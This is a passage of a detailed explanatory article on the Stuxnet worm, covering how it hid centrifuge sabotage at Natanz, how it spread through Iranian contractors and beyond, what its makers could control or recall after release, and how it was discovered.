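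Old speed readings were good enough because a rotor's speed hardly changes in normal operation, and an operator would expect to see a steady 63,000 rpm. A frozen pressure reading might have looked suspicious because pressure fluctuates.

For the speed attack, Symantec's dossier instead says that Stuxnet recorded the converters' earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC through the library file it had replaced on the Windows computer. Langner's later, more detailed explanation accounts for a normal-looking display without playback, but it doesn't completely rule out Symantec's version, because the replaced file could also have altered the readings. On either account, a screen that showed rotor speeds would have shown normal ones, and the 21-second recording was part of the valve attack.

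The speed attack also kept the plant's staff from stepping in by other means. Albright and colleagues report that its commands switched off the converters' warnings and safety controls. The attack also suspended a routine that the controller normally ran every tenth of a second. Symantec points out that if this routine contained the plant's emergency shutdown, operators who noticed the problem could not have used the shutdown to stop the machines safely.

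Engineers using an infected computer would have had trouble finding the cause with two of the usual diagnostic methods, inspecting the controller's program and reinstalling it. When they read the program, Stuxnet's replacement library file showed them a clean copy and left Stuxnet's own blocks off the list. If they loaded a fresh main program, the file infected it on its way to the controller.

The concealment was far from perfect, particularly in the later versions. Langner thinks staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. In his laboratory, an infected WinCC computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data Stuxnet had put there. A specialist watching the network traffic could not have missed these queries. But someone first had to suspect the control system, and there was usually a more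 ordinary explanation for a broken rotor at Natanz.

### Slow wear or sudden destruction

The code monitored the pressure closely and stopped the attack before the gas turned solid. Langner estimates that leaving the valves closed until the gas solidified would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller. Iranian engineers could then have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that the valve attack was meant to put extra stress on the rotors so that they would fail early, often after the attack was over.

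He sees the same restraint in the speed attack, which left the Cascade Protection System working even though the makers already had code that could have interfered with it. The timing also fits that reading. At the acceleration that Albright and colleagues calculated, the rotors would have needed about one and a half more minutes to reach 1,410 Hz from a start at 1,064 Hz, or about four more minutes from 1,007 Hz.

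Iran's spare centrifuges gave Stuxnet's makers a practical reason to go slowly. By Langner's count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. It could have replaced everything it lost in a single attack and then looked for the saboteur. Pakistan's programme had survived the loss of about 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981. With repeated, unexplained failures, Iran would still lose centrifuges, and its engineers would also doubt their design, workmanship and control system. Schneier argued similarly in 2010 that brief changes of speed spread over months cause intermittent faults, which are harder to diagnose.

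The Institute for Science and International Security instead thinks that Stuxnet's operators replaced the valve attack with the speed attack to destroy more centrifuges than the valve attack could. Two features of the speed attack support this view. It commanded a speed very close to the rotor's breaking point, and it synchronised several cascades, which made it more conspicuous. Langner himself thinks that the makers of the later versions had become less worried about being discovered.

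The two views are compatible if the makers became more aggressive without giving up on secrecy. The evidence for deliberate slow wear is strongest in Stuxnet 0.5, which had a pressure limit and emptied the cascade. The month-long waits in the later versions still suggest a gradual campaign, as Langner argued at the end of 2010, before anyone had identified the older version. But each run could plausibly break many rotors at once, and the code did not adjust the next run to the number that had broken. The speed trigger counted only frequency readings, so the next attack would start on schedule as long as enough converters were still running at the right speed.

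## How did Stuxnet cross the air gap and then spread around the world?

The target check and the trigger mattered only once Stuxnet had reached a computer that programmed the right controllers. To get it across the air gap at Natanz, people had to carry a copy in with the files, drives or laptops they brought to work. Unlike Stuxnet 0.5, the 1.x versions could copy themselves to most Windows computers that shared a network or a drive with an infected one, so they also spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with uranium enrichment.

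### Project files, drives and local networks

Stuxnet 0.5 added itself to engineers' Step 7 project files on an infected computer's hard disk, and to project archives on any portable drive that somebody plugged in. McDonald and colleagues found no other way that it spread. It infected another computer when someone there opened an infected project in Step 7, whether the project had arrived on a drive or by email. Langner points out that it could not infect a computer that lacked the engineering software.

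Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through Siemens project files, so it stayed among people who programmed Siemens controllers and exchanged projects with one another. Anyone who worked on the controllers at Natanz belonged to that group, but the worm could not reach the plant until someone in the group shared an infected file. The 1.x versions still spread through project files but could also spread in several other ways.

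| Route | 0.5 | June 2009 version | March and April 2010 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected Step 7 projects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Portable drives with no Step 7 project on them | No | Yes, through the Windows autorun feature | Yes, through a flaw in the way Windows displayed shortcuts |
| Shared folders on a local network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flaws in two Windows network services | No | Yes | Yes |
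| Servers running WinCC, the control-room software | No | Yes | Yes |

Autorun is a Windows feature that can start a program when a user plugs in a drive. The shortcut flaw was more useful to the attackers because the worm ran as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. It was a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has fixed it. One of the two network flaws, in the printer-sharing service, was also unfixed, although Symantec later discovered that a security magazine had described it in April 2009. Microsoft had fixed the other in 2008, so the worm could use it only on computers without the update.

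Symantec thinks the makers intended the worm, once inside an organisation, to spread between office computers over the local network. A portable drive would then carry it the last step, to an engineer's computer that was never connected to an untrusted network.

Langner offers two guesses about why the makers added all this in 2009. They may have lost the means of infecting authorised staff's computers directly, or outside firms that they could not reach may have installed the centrifuge drive system. In either case, they would have had to rely on the worm spreading itself through other people's networks. He adds that a self-copying worm could also have revealed secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about.

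### Contractors and trusted connections

Langner found that Stuxnet copied itself only between computers on the same logical network, or computers whose users exchanged files on portable drives. It never tried random internet addresses one after another, as many worms do.

A worm with these limits can still travel far if contractors carry it between customers, and Langner describes how this might have happened. A contractor who works at Natanz connects an infected laptop to the network of another customer, such as a cement plant. Other contractors connect their own computers to the plant's network and take the worm to their own customers. Eventually someone in the chain uses a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that makes a distant computer part of a local network. The worm can then cross a continent while staying within what it treats as the local network. In that sense it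 did travel over the internet, but only through connections that companies had set up on purpose.

The same habits could have brought the worm into the plant. Symantec suggested that it got in through an insider or a third party with access to the site, such as a contractor, who might not have known. Officials gave a similar account to David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who attributed the worm to the United States and Israel. In Sanger (2012), *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, they say the two countries relied on engineers and maintenance workers, some of them spies and others unwitting. One of the planners told Sanger that "there is always an idiot around who doesn't think much about the thumb drive". Portable drives were critical for the first variants, and the attackers later developed more sophisticated methods, which the article does not describe.

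### The log inside each copy

Researchers can trace the 1.x versions more fully than most malware because the worm recorded its own route. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it logged within itself the time, the version of Windows, the computer's name and the name of its domain, the group of computers that an organisation manages together. The 2010 versions also recorded network addresses. Each new copy carried all the earlier entries, so a single file from the end of a chain listed every computer back to the first.

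When Symantec published its dossier in September 2010, it had too few samples to learn much from these logs. It kept collecting samples and received others from ESET, F-Secure, Kaspersky, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro. By February 2011 it had 3,280 different samples of the three 1.x versions, and their logs recorded about 12,000 infections. Its researchers traced these back to ten initial infections in five organisations, all of which had a presence in Iran.

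The logs also contained about 1,800 different domain names. One company can have several domains, but five organisations are unlikely to have had nearly that many between them. Symantec concluded that the worm had spread beyond the original five through their partners. It also reasoned that the real target must have been close to these five in network terms, since the worm spread only by local routes.

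The March 2010 version caused 69 per cent of the recorded infections, or roughly 8,300, and all of them traced back to one computer in one organisation. The attackers also introduced the June 2009 and April 2010 versions in that organisation, but neither spread nearly as far. The June 2009 version had fewer ways to spread, and Symantec recovered few samples of it. The April version's limited spread is harder to explain, because it was almost identical to the March version. Symantec suggested that the March infection might have begun in a department with looser security, or that missing samples had skewed the data. The April version also started seven weeks later, so it had less time to spread before antivirus companies began to detect the worm that summer.

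These figures are partial, since the recorded infections amount to about an eighth of the 100,000 infected computers that Symantec counted by other means. The dates depend on the clocks of the infected computers, which may have been wrong or set to different time zones. In Symantec's diagram, most branches are long single lines, as if each computer had infected just one other. Limits on how often the worm copied itself explain part of this, but Symantec attributes most of it to missing samples.

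The gaps in the logs are not random either. A computer appears only if somebody handed over a copy of the worm from that computer or from one further along the chain of infection. The logs are therefore least informative about Natanz itself, because a branch that ended inside a closed plant, whose owner shared nothing with foreign antivirus companies, would have left no trace.

### The first five victims

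Symantec did not publish the names of the five organisations. The Russian security firm Kaspersky published them in November 2014, in *Stuxnet: Zero victims*, after analysing more than 2,000 Stuxnet files and using the computer and domain names in their logs. The dates below come from Symantec and the names from Kaspersky.

| First infection | Version | Organisation | Full days since compilation |
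|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2009 | June 2009 | Foolad Technic | 0 (12 hours) |
| 28 June 2009 | June 2009 | Behpajooh | 6 |
| 7 July 2009 | June 2009 | Neda Industrial Group | 14 |
| 19 July 2009 | June 2009 | Control-Gostar Jahed | 26 |
| 23 March 2010 | March 2010 | Behpajooh | 22 |
| 26 April 2010 | April 2010 | Foolad Technic | 11 |
| 11 May 2010 (three computers) | April 2010 | "Kala", probably Kalaye Electric | 26 to 27 |
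| 13 May 2010 | April 2010 | Behpajooh | 28 |

Four of the five worked in industrial automation. Foolad Technic, in Isfahan, built control systems for steel and power plants and mentioned Siemens S7 controllers and Profibus in its description of its work. Behpajooh was also an automation company in Isfahan. Neda was on an American sanctions list for illegal exports to Iran of goods with possible military uses. Control-Gostar Jahed, in Tehran, was not on the list, but it worked for some of Iran's largest oil, metals and energy companies. Companies like these hold plans of their customers' plants and send engineers to the sites.

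The fifth company's identity is the least certain. One of its computers was named KALASERVER, which could refer to either of two sanctioned companies, Kala Naft or Kalaye Electric. Kaspersky thinks Kalaye Electric is more likely and describes it as the main manufacturer of the IR-1. Iran had also developed and tested its centrifuges there before moving much of that work to Natanz. Such a company would be an obvious way into the plant, and Kaspersky was surprised that the attackers had not tried it in 2009.

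Langner wrote in 2011 that Symantec's analysis of the spread seemed plausible to his team, but that they could not check it without the data. Kaspersky's work is a partial check. Kaspersky found the same five starting points, but its samples must overlap with Symantec's, since it was one of the firms that gave Symantec samples. The two also disagree about one date. Kaspersky says Control-Gostar Jahed was infected on 7 July 2009, the same day as Neda, whereas Symantec says 19 July.

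The attackers evidently chose at least some of these firms with care. Ten months after their first attempt at Foolad Technic, they returned and infected the same computer with a new version. The first attempt came only 12 hours after the program was compiled, and Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a portable drive, which could hardly have reached Isfahan so quickly. If the clocks were right, the attackers had a faster way in, but Kaspersky does not say what it was. At the fifth organisation, Symantec thinks somebody plugged the same infected drive into three computers in turn, although according to the logs two of the three first infections were only 17 seconds apart, which leaves little time to move a drive between computers.

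Getting into Natanz may not have been the only purpose. Stuxnet also collected information about the Step 7 projects it found, and Kaspersky suggests that this was reason enough to infect Neda. In the logs Kaspersky had, the worm never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed.

The worldwide spread began at Behpajooh. The computer infected with the March 2010 version changed its network address six days later, which suggests it was a laptop that connected to the company's network from time to time. On 24 April the worm passed from Behpajooh to a network with the domain name MSCCO. Kaspersky thinks this was most likely Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, whose plant is also near Isfahan. A complex that size has many computers and deals with dozens of other companies. Within two or three months the worm had infected thousands of machines, and by July this branch had reached companies in Russia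 and Belarus.

### Counting infected computers from the servers

The figure of 100,000 computers comes instead from traffic that Symantec recorded. Infected machines with an internet connection contacted one of two command-and-control servers. Symantec got permission to redirect that traffic to its centre in Dublin, as iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* describes, and began recording it on 20 July 2010. Each message included the computer's name, its internal and external addresses, its version of Windows and whether it had Step 7.

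By 29 September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in over 155 countries, behind more than 40,000 external IP addresses (computers in an office usually share one). About 60 per cent of the computers were in Iran, and some 40,000 were elsewhere. Symantec inferred from the concentration in Iran that the attack had started there, and the logs later confirmed this.

The count leaves out computers that could not reach the servers, including those behind an air gap, and any machine cleaned before 20 July, more than a year after the first 1.x infection. From 22 August, no new infections appeared from Iran. Symantec thought Iran had probably blocked the connections, so the Iranian share is likely too low. Kaspersky writes of "hundreds of thousands" of infected computers, which is possible given these gaps, but it does not explain where the number comes from.

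So neither the server data nor the logs could be expected to show an isolated computer in the plant that Stuxnet was built to attack.

### Did a programming error let it out?

The best-known explanation is that the worm started inside Natanz and escaped. Officials told Sanger about a White House briefing in the summer of 2010, shortly after a new variant had gone into the plant. The briefers said an error in the code had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer when he connected it to the centrifuges. They said that when he left Natanz and went online, the worm did not detect that it was outside the plant and began to copy itself around the world. One briefer thought the Israelis had modified the code but did not know whether Americans had taken part. Vice President Biden blamed Israel outright, but Sanger could not establish who had introduced the error.

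In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they at first assumed that intelligence officials had released the worm on the internet in the hope that it would reach Iran's nuclear plants.

Langner objects that the jump from the centrifuges to the engineer's computer was technically impossible. An infected controller held only the payload, not the Windows program that installed and spread the worm, so it could not infect a laptop. Larry Constantine, a professor and software designer, had raised the same objection in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, according to Softpedia's *Expert: Stuxnet Did Not Escape Into the Wild* (2012). He added that the worm could not have escaped over the internet as Sanger described, because it spread only through local networks and removable drives.

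Both objections are sound, but Sanger's story could still be true with a small correction. An engineer who worked on the centrifuges might have caught the worm from another Windows computer in the plant, or from a drive or a project file, and an official without technical training could easily have described this as connecting a computer to the centrifuges. The worm's limit to local networks does not rule out the second half of the story either, since a VPN or a portable drive could have taken it further.

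The logs are a more serious problem for the story that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz. Liam O'Murchu, who co-wrote Symantec's dossier, returned to them in November 2014, when Kim Zetter's book on Stuxnet, *Countdown to Zero Day*, was published. In a passage reposted on the forum MalwareTips, he wrote that "every Stuxnet sample we have ever seen originated outside of Natanz". *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) and *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (Goodin, 2014) both contrast this with the escape story. If one of these copies had been released inside the plant, its log would begin with a computer there, but the logs begin at Foolad Technic, Behpajooh and the other companies. Sanger's first idea was therefore closer to the evidence than his later one, except that the attackers picked a few companies instead of releasing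 the worm on the open internet.

A copy could still have left Natanz. If a chain started at Behpajooh and went in and out of the plant on a contractor's laptop, its log would still begin at Behpajooh. Neither Symantec's dossier nor Kaspersky's article describes such a chain, but both companies worked from a fraction of the infections. The logs also do not cover Stuxnet 0.5, so they do not conflict with the Dutch reports that an agent took an early version into the plant.

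Stuxnet's 1.x versions started outside Natanz and had to spread from computer to computer to get in. The infections elsewhere were by-products of this way of getting in. The branch that Kaspersky traced went from a contractor to a steel company and then to that company's partners, and it did not need to pass through the enrichment plant. "Escape from Natanz" is therefore the wrong description of the spread that made the worm famous.

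### How much spread the makers expected

According to Sanger's account, the worm was never supposed to leave the machines at Natanz. That is hard to believe of the 1.x versions, whose infections began at other companies. Symantec describes limits on dates and on the number of copies in the spreading routines, but no test of whether a computer belonged to the plant. The target check applied only to controllers. No copy from June 2009 onwards detected that its surroundings had changed, and this did not require a fault in the code.

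The briefers may still have meant a real change when they spoke of a modification. The March 2010 version was the first to use the shortcut flaw, and it spread furthest. A White House official could reasonably have called that a mistake, even though the new route worked as its programmers intended. Kaspersky, too, blames "certain errors or design flaws" for the wider spread but doesn't say what they were.

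Langner thinks the attackers foresaw infections outside the target and accepted them. His main evidence is that infected computers reported their names and addresses to the command-and-control servers. These reports would have shown the attackers which contractors worked at Natanz and who their other customers were. They would have been of little use if the worm had been meant to stay on isolated computers. Symantec is less definite, calling the extra infections unintentional side effects in one passage and suggesting in another that the attackers may have considered them necessary for reaching the target.

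The limits on copying also show that the makers expected the worm to reach computers they did not want it to reach. For example, a drive stopped carrying the worm after it had infected three computers. The makers would not have added such a limit unless they cared how far the worm went, so they probably wanted less spread than they got. The anger that Sanger reports at the White House is consistent with this, but his sources describe what political leaders learned in the summer of 2010, which may have been quite different from what the programmers had known for a year.

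The attackers could not easily have predicted how far Stuxnet would spread. Kaspersky found that the worm hardly spread after infecting Behpajooh in June 2009 and May 2010, while the March 2010 infection there led to others around the world. If Kaspersky is right about the reason, the difference came from a single connection to a steel company a month after the attackers had released that version.

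## How much could its makers see, change or stop after release?

Stuxnet's makers could reach some of the released copies through their command-and-control servers. This link crossed an air gap only if somebody carried something in, and it did not extend to the controllers. The sabotage therefore ran without command, but the makers could have given orders to thousands of ordinary office computers for as long as they held the servers.

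### What infected computers reported

A 1.x copy tested for an internet connection by contacting two well-known websites. If the test succeeded, it sent a short report to one of two command-and-control servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, whose addresses suggested football sites. It sent the report as an ordinary web request, which company firewalls usually let through. According to Symantec, the report identified the computer and its domain, showed whether Step 7 or WinCC was present, and contained the location of a Step 7 project if the worm had recorded one.

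The makers could learn from these reports which companies had the worm and which of their computers could program controllers. None of the fields that Symantec identified covered the controllers themselves, so the makers could not learn from them whether a controller had passed the target check, how far its counter had got or what had happened to the motors. A laptop that carried the worm into Natanz and later went online would have sent much the same report as one that had only been taken to a cement plant, apart from any hint in the name of a project file.

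The makers needed other sources to learn what was happening inside the plant. Officials told Sanger that the United States later intercepted communications showing that the Iranians were mystified when centrifuges began to fail in 2008. The officials also described a "beacon", an earlier program meant to map how the plant's computers controlled the centrifuges. Such intelligence could help the makers plan the next version, but it would have come too late to correct an attack that lasted 15 or 50 minutes.

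### Sending new code

A server could answer a report with a program, which the infected computer then ran. The makers could have used this to send a spying tool, a newer version of Stuxnet or an instruction to delete the worm. They could also have changed the server addresses. By February 2011 Symantec had seen no extra programs or changed addresses. This is weak evidence that the makers never sent either, because Symantec began watching the traffic only in July 2010 and never had samples from most of the infected computers.

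In the 2010 versions, the makers moved the server addresses so that they could change a copy's settings without rebuilding the whole program. These settings included switches for blocking installation, controlling updates and turning some spreading methods on or off.

Stuxnet 0.5 had a simpler link. Its four servers, in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand, all displayed the front page of an invented advertising agency called Media Suffix. An infected computer reported the successful infection to a server, then checked for an update. McDonald and colleagues describe this version as "designed to be autonomous", because it had to work on networks without internet access.

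The makers also set Stuxnet 0.5 to stop contacting its servers after 11 January 2009, but let it keep spreading until 4 July. For almost six months, the worm could infect new computers without reporting them. McDonald and colleagues do not explain why the two dates differ.

Both generations of Stuxnet could also pass updates between infected computers on a local network. Two computers compared version numbers, and the one with the newer version sent it to the other. One updated computer could update all the other infected computers on its network. Symantec thinks this was meant to reach computers that had no internet access but shared a network with one that did.

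A plant's internal network might have no such computer. Somebody then had to bring in the newer version, for example on a drive, before the infected computers could share it. Step 7 projects could also carry updates. If an engineer opened a project containing a newer version than the one on the computer, it installed itself. This could work even on a computer with no network connection.

The makers seem to have changed Stuxnet mostly by releasing it again, as when they infected the same computer at Foolad Technic a second time. If the old copy had still been running and online, they could have updated it from a server. They may have reinfected the computer because somebody had cleaned it, or because they had a delivery method they trusted more.

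### Limits set before release

The makers could not count on reaching every copy, so they wrote limits into the code. The entries for 1.x come from Symantec, which based most of its description on the March 2010 version.

| Limit | Version | What it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2009 | 0.5 | Contact with the servers |
| 4 July 2009 | 0.5 | Spread to new computers |
| Three infections from one drive | 1.x | The worm's presence on that drive |
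| 21 days after a computer's infection | 1.x | Copying from that computer to drives |
| 1 June 2011 | 1.x | Use of the flaw in the printer-sharing service |
| 24 June 2012 | 1.x | Installation on new computers and copying to drives |
| A marker in the Windows settings | 1.x | Installation on that computer |

The worm exited without installing itself if it found the marker, the number 19790509, in a particular place in the Windows settings. Symantec thinks the number was probably a "do not infect" sign, which the makers could have used to protect their own computers. The number could be read as the date 9 May 1979, when Iran's new Islamic government executed Habib Elghanian, the first Jew it put to death. Symantec warns against treating this as a clue to who made the worm, since the number may be random and attackers have a motive to implicate somebody else.

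The limits on drives slowed the worm but did not cap the number of infections. Suppose each infected computer passes the worm to only one drive, and each drive infects three new computers before the worm deletes itself from the drive. One infected computer leads to three more, those three lead to nine, and after ten rounds the total is 88,573. The worm kept no count across all its copies, so it could not have stopped at a set total. The drive limits also did not apply to copies that travelled over a local network.

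The stop dates were stricter, but they depended on each infected computer's clock, so a machine set to an earlier year could have kept installing and spreading the worm after the date had passed. The makers compiled the first 1.x version 12 days before Stuxnet 0.5 was due to stop spreading, which is consistent with an orderly replacement.

The makers set Stuxnet 1.x to stop spreading about three years after they first compiled it. It could therefore go on infecting unprotected computers for two years after a Belarusian antivirus company reported it on 17 June 2010. The April 2010 version made few changes, but one of them loosened a limit on the worm's spread, a month after the March version had gone out, by setting a later end date for copying to drives.

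### Recall from online computers

Both generations of Stuxnet contained an uninstall routine, which would have been the obvious starting point for a recall (stopping or removing released code from a distance). In 1.x, the routine deleted the worm's main program, its settings, the drivers that started and hid it, and the replacement Step 7 library. A program sent from a server could have started the routine on any computer that was still reporting.

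The makers could also have written the "do not infect" marker to a cleaned computer to prevent infected drives from bringing the worm back. One setting could make an infected computer remove the worm from drives instead of copying it to them. Together, these features could have cleared much of the worldwide infection, though only from computers that were switched on and able to reach a server. No researcher has reported seeing an order to do this.

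The makers' opportunity to communicate with infected computers through the worm's two known servers ended in July 2010. By 20 July, 33 days after the first public report of the worm, Symantec was receiving the traffic meant for those servers. It used the data sent by infected computers to help warn their owners.

Traffic to the servers had already been redirected for a month when Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked connections to them in August. The block, which apparently shows in Symantec's count from 22 August, therefore mainly cut off Symantec's data from Iran. Langner dates the loss of online control to this block, but that could be right only if the makers had already moved some computers to other servers, and Symantec found no sign of that.

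### The removal command for Flame

The operators of Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East, later carried out a recall of this kind. Flame shared part of its code base with Stuxnet 0.5. About a week after details of Flame became public on 28 May 2012, its operators sent some infected computers a program that removed it.

The Register (2012) reports that the program deleted more than 160 files and four folders, then overwrote the disk space with random characters so nobody could recover them. Symantec caught the command on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers allow attackers to infect. On an ordinary computer, the malware would have disappeared without the user noticing.

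Flame already had a removal function named SUICIDE, but its operators sent a separate module to remove it. IT World Canada reports that Symantec did not know why. The latest version of the module dated from 9 May, so the operators had prepared for a clean-up at least 19 days before Flame became public.

The command to delete the Flame spyware went only to computers that contacted servers the operators still controlled. *Flame spy virus gets order to vanish* (Chapman, 2012) quotes Symantec as saying that the command reached "several compromised computers". The total may have been higher, since Symantec could see only its own decoy computers. *Flamer Malware Spied on Middle East for More Than Five Years* (Lemos, 2012) describes records from two Flame servers. In March 2012 one had controlled at least 1,000 computers, and the operators had used the other to delete the spyware.

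Sending the command was also risky. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told the Los Angeles Times, in *Attackers try to wipe Flame virus from infected computers* (2012), that the operators had been willing to connect to servers "which could be watched". The servers were watched, and researchers got a copy of the removal program. They already had copies of Flame, so the operators could no longer hide the malware itself, though they could still hide from individual victims what had been on their computers.

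Stuxnet's makers could have tried the same until they lost their servers. It would have been less effective, because deleting a spying program ends the spying, whereas an infected controller can continue an attack without the Windows computer.

### Recall from isolated computers

Somebody would have had to carry a recall command into an isolated network, just as somebody had carried in the worm.

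A version that deleted itself immediately would not have spread far, because it would have left nothing behind to update the next computer. It would have had to stay on each machine for some time and keep spreading before it removed itself. The makers would in effect have been releasing a second worm to remove the first, with the same uncertainty about where it would go, and it might have missed the one engineer's computer that mattered.

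For these computers the stop date was more dependable than the update channel, because it did not have to be delivered. But it stopped only some of the worm's activity. Symantec describes date checks in the routines for installing and spreading the worm, but none in the replacement Step 7 library. A computer infected before June 2012 may therefore have kept altering and hiding controller code after that date.

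### Recall from infected controllers

Langner argues that the attackers "lacked the technical capability to call the attack off". He found no logic in the worm for disabling the malicious code on a controller. The only remedy was for engineers to load a complete, legitimate program from a clean computer, and Langner says the makers could not have prompted this without contacting Natanz or Tehran. Anyone who knew what to look for could easily have identified a clean computer, because Stuxnet renamed the original Siemens library and an ordinary file search would have found the renamed file on an infected machine.

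Uninstalling Stuxnet at Natanz might have exposed the sabotage without stopping it. The uninstall routine removed files from Windows but left the controller's program as it was, so the code there would have kept counting and attacking. The routine would also have deleted the replacement library that hid this code from Step 7, so an engineer who then inspected the controller from the cleaned computer could have seen the extra blocks.

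During the speed attack, the infected Windows computer could send a controller only one signal, a flag that made it start at the same time as the other controllers. Neither Symantec nor Langner describes a signal to stop. The controller's state machine had no end date, so an infected S7-315 could have kept attacking after June 2012.

Symantec found that the worm contained some code for cleaning a controller, which slightly qualifies Langner's conclusion. When an engineer deleted a block that stored the controller's system configuration, the replacement library might disinfect the controller. The makers had no command to trigger this themselves.

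Stuxnet's makers might have been able to write an update that removed the malicious blocks from a controller, since the replacement library on an infected engineer's computer could already change controller programs. That computer would have had to receive the update and then connect to the right controller. At Natanz it was probably isolated, so the makers would have depended on another chain of drives and laptops to deliver the update. Langner's claim is therefore correct for the worm as released and very nearly correct for what its makers could have done afterwards.

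### The reported decision to continue

According to Sanger, President Obama discussed stopping the attacks at the White House in the summer of 2010, within days of officials learning that the worm had spread. "Should we shut this thing down?" he asked at a meeting with Vice President Biden and Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, according to members of his national security team who were in the room. Fox News repeats their account in *Obama continued accelerated use of Bush era Stuxnet computer attacks on Iran*. His advisers told him it was unclear how much the Iranians knew about the code. Obama said he did not think they had enough information, and he ordered the attacks to continue.

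Sanger writes that another version hit Natanz within a week. None of the recovered versions fits that date, because the last one was already infecting Iranian companies in April and May. Either the officials misremembered the order of events or there was a later version that has never been found. Symantec thinks a further version probably existed, because in July 2010 researchers found a Stuxnet driver, signed with the second of the two stolen certificates, without the program it belonged to. Nothing else connects that driver with the attack Sanger describes.

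The makers still controlled some of the attack, so Langner goes too far when he objects that the whole discussion overlooks their inability to stop it. Obama could have decided to send no new versions into Iran. If the meeting took place before 20 July, the makers could also have ordered infected computers that were online to delete the worm. Neither step would have removed the code already running on infected controllers at Natanz, or taken back the copies that antivirus companies were already studying.

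## How was Stuxnet discovered?

Stuxnet was discovered after a customer in Iran told VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, in June 2010 that its computers kept showing the Windows error screen and restarting for no apparent reason. Sergey Ulasen, who led the team behind the company's antivirus engine, described the case in Kaspersky's 2011 interview *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*.

Ulasen at first suspected a badly configured copy of Windows or a clash between two programs. He changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same fault, including some with a fresh installation of Windows. His contact near Tehran, a friend and security specialist, had already tried to solve the problem himself. The two spent a Saturday on the phone while Ulasen was at a wedding. On the Monday he connected to an infected computer remotely and, after a long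 search, found the malware.

Ulasen and his colleagues worked out that Stuxnet used unknown flaws to get into fully updated Windows computers. Its drivers carried a genuine certificate from the hardware company Realtek, which they concluded somebody had stolen. Ulasen does not name the customer or explain why the computers crashed.

### From the first report to the target

VirusBlokAda tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek privately but got no proper response. Ulasen then published some details on the company's website and on a security forum. He later thought this had been the wrong approach, because a small company needed personal contacts to reach decision-makers. He got through to Microsoft's security team only after Andreas Marx of AV-Test, which tests antivirus products, stepped in.

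The journalist Brian Krebs was the first to write about Stuxnet, in mid-July, and the researcher Frank Boldewin was the first to connect it with Siemens's WinCC software. Most of the dates below come from Symantec. The date for Langner's team comes from *Stuxnet analysis by Langner*, on the website of his company, The Langner Group.

| Date in 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | VirusBlokAda reports the worm and its use of the Windows shortcut flaw |
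| 13 July | Symantec gives the worm its own name, W32.Temphid |
| 16 July | Microsoft warns users about the shortcut flaw; Verisign revokes Realtek's certificate |
| 17 July | ESET finds a Stuxnet driver signed with a certificate from a second company, JMicron |
| 19 July | Siemens says it is investigating reports of malware on WinCC systems; Symantec adopts the name Stuxnet |
| 22 July | Verisign revokes JMicron's certificate |
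| 2 August | Microsoft fixes the shortcut flaw |
| 6 August | Symantec reports that the worm can put code on controllers and hide it |
| 14 September | Microsoft fixes the printer-sharing flaw and reports two more flaws that Symantec had found |
| 16 September | Langner's team publishes its finding that the target was Iran's nuclear programme |
| 30 September | Symantec presents its full analysis |

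Revoking a certificate withdraws the assurance that software signed with it comes from the company it names, but revocation did not fix the flaws Stuxnet used. The shortcut flaw remained unpatched for 46 days after VirusBlokAda's report and the printer flaw for 89, so the worm could infect even a fully updated computer during that time.

Before 13 July, Symantec's software was already detecting the worm under the catch-all name "Trojan Horse", but nobody at the company yet knew that it was unusual.

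### Why the purpose took longer to find

Antivirus analysts routinely take Windows programs apart, so they could work out fairly quickly how Stuxnet installed itself, hid and spread. The analysis was still a lot of work. Symantec's dossier took many people three months, and VirusBlokAda sometimes had to give up a thorough analysis because it lacked the staff.

The payload was harder to analyze because part of it ran on Siemens controllers, in a low-level language that few antivirus analysts had reason to learn. Translating the instructions wasn't enough to explain their purpose, since an instruction may only write the number 1,410 to an address. To recognize that as sabotage, an analyst has to know three things that an infected office computer doesn't show: that the address belongs to a frequency converter, that the number is a speed in hertz, and that the motor drives a centrifuge that breaks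 at about that speed.

Langner's team worked on industrial control systems rather than IT security, and downloaded a copy of the worm after hearing rumours that it might target them. Within hours, the team recognised the attack from odd network traffic in its laboratory. Boldewin had already made the Siemens connection in July, and Symantec had reported the tampering with controllers 41 days before Langner's team named the target, but neither had established whose controllers the worm was meant to alter. Given this earlier work, the Langner Group is too sweeping when it now says that all the IT security experts had been "looking in the wrong direction" because they expected malware to steal or manipulate data.

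Langner's company says that for months nobody wanted to believe the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Symantec was more cautious. The February 2011 edition of its dossier still begins by describing the target as an industrial control system, probably in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant", although later pages explain the attack on high-speed motors in detail.

In 2010 Langner first assumed that Stuxnet's two attacks ran at the same time, with the valve attack perhaps disabling the plant's protection system while the rotors changed speed. When he found no coordination between them in the code, he decided that the speed attack must have come first, because it was simpler. The discovery of Stuxnet 0.5 showed that the valve attack had come first.

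Iran, which had the most infected computers and the damaged plant, added little to the public analysis. Iranian officials did not officially respond to VirusBlokAda, and Ulasen's friend asked never to be named. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed his publications. Staff at Natanz may have known more, but they have not published anything.

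### What gave it away

Nobody has identified the person who sent Stuxnet 0.5 to a public scanning service in November 2007. It could have been a suspicious victim or even one of the makers checking whether antivirus programs would detect it. No company recognised the file until McDonald and colleagues identified it more than five years later. They were looking for it because clues in later versions had suggested that other versions existed.

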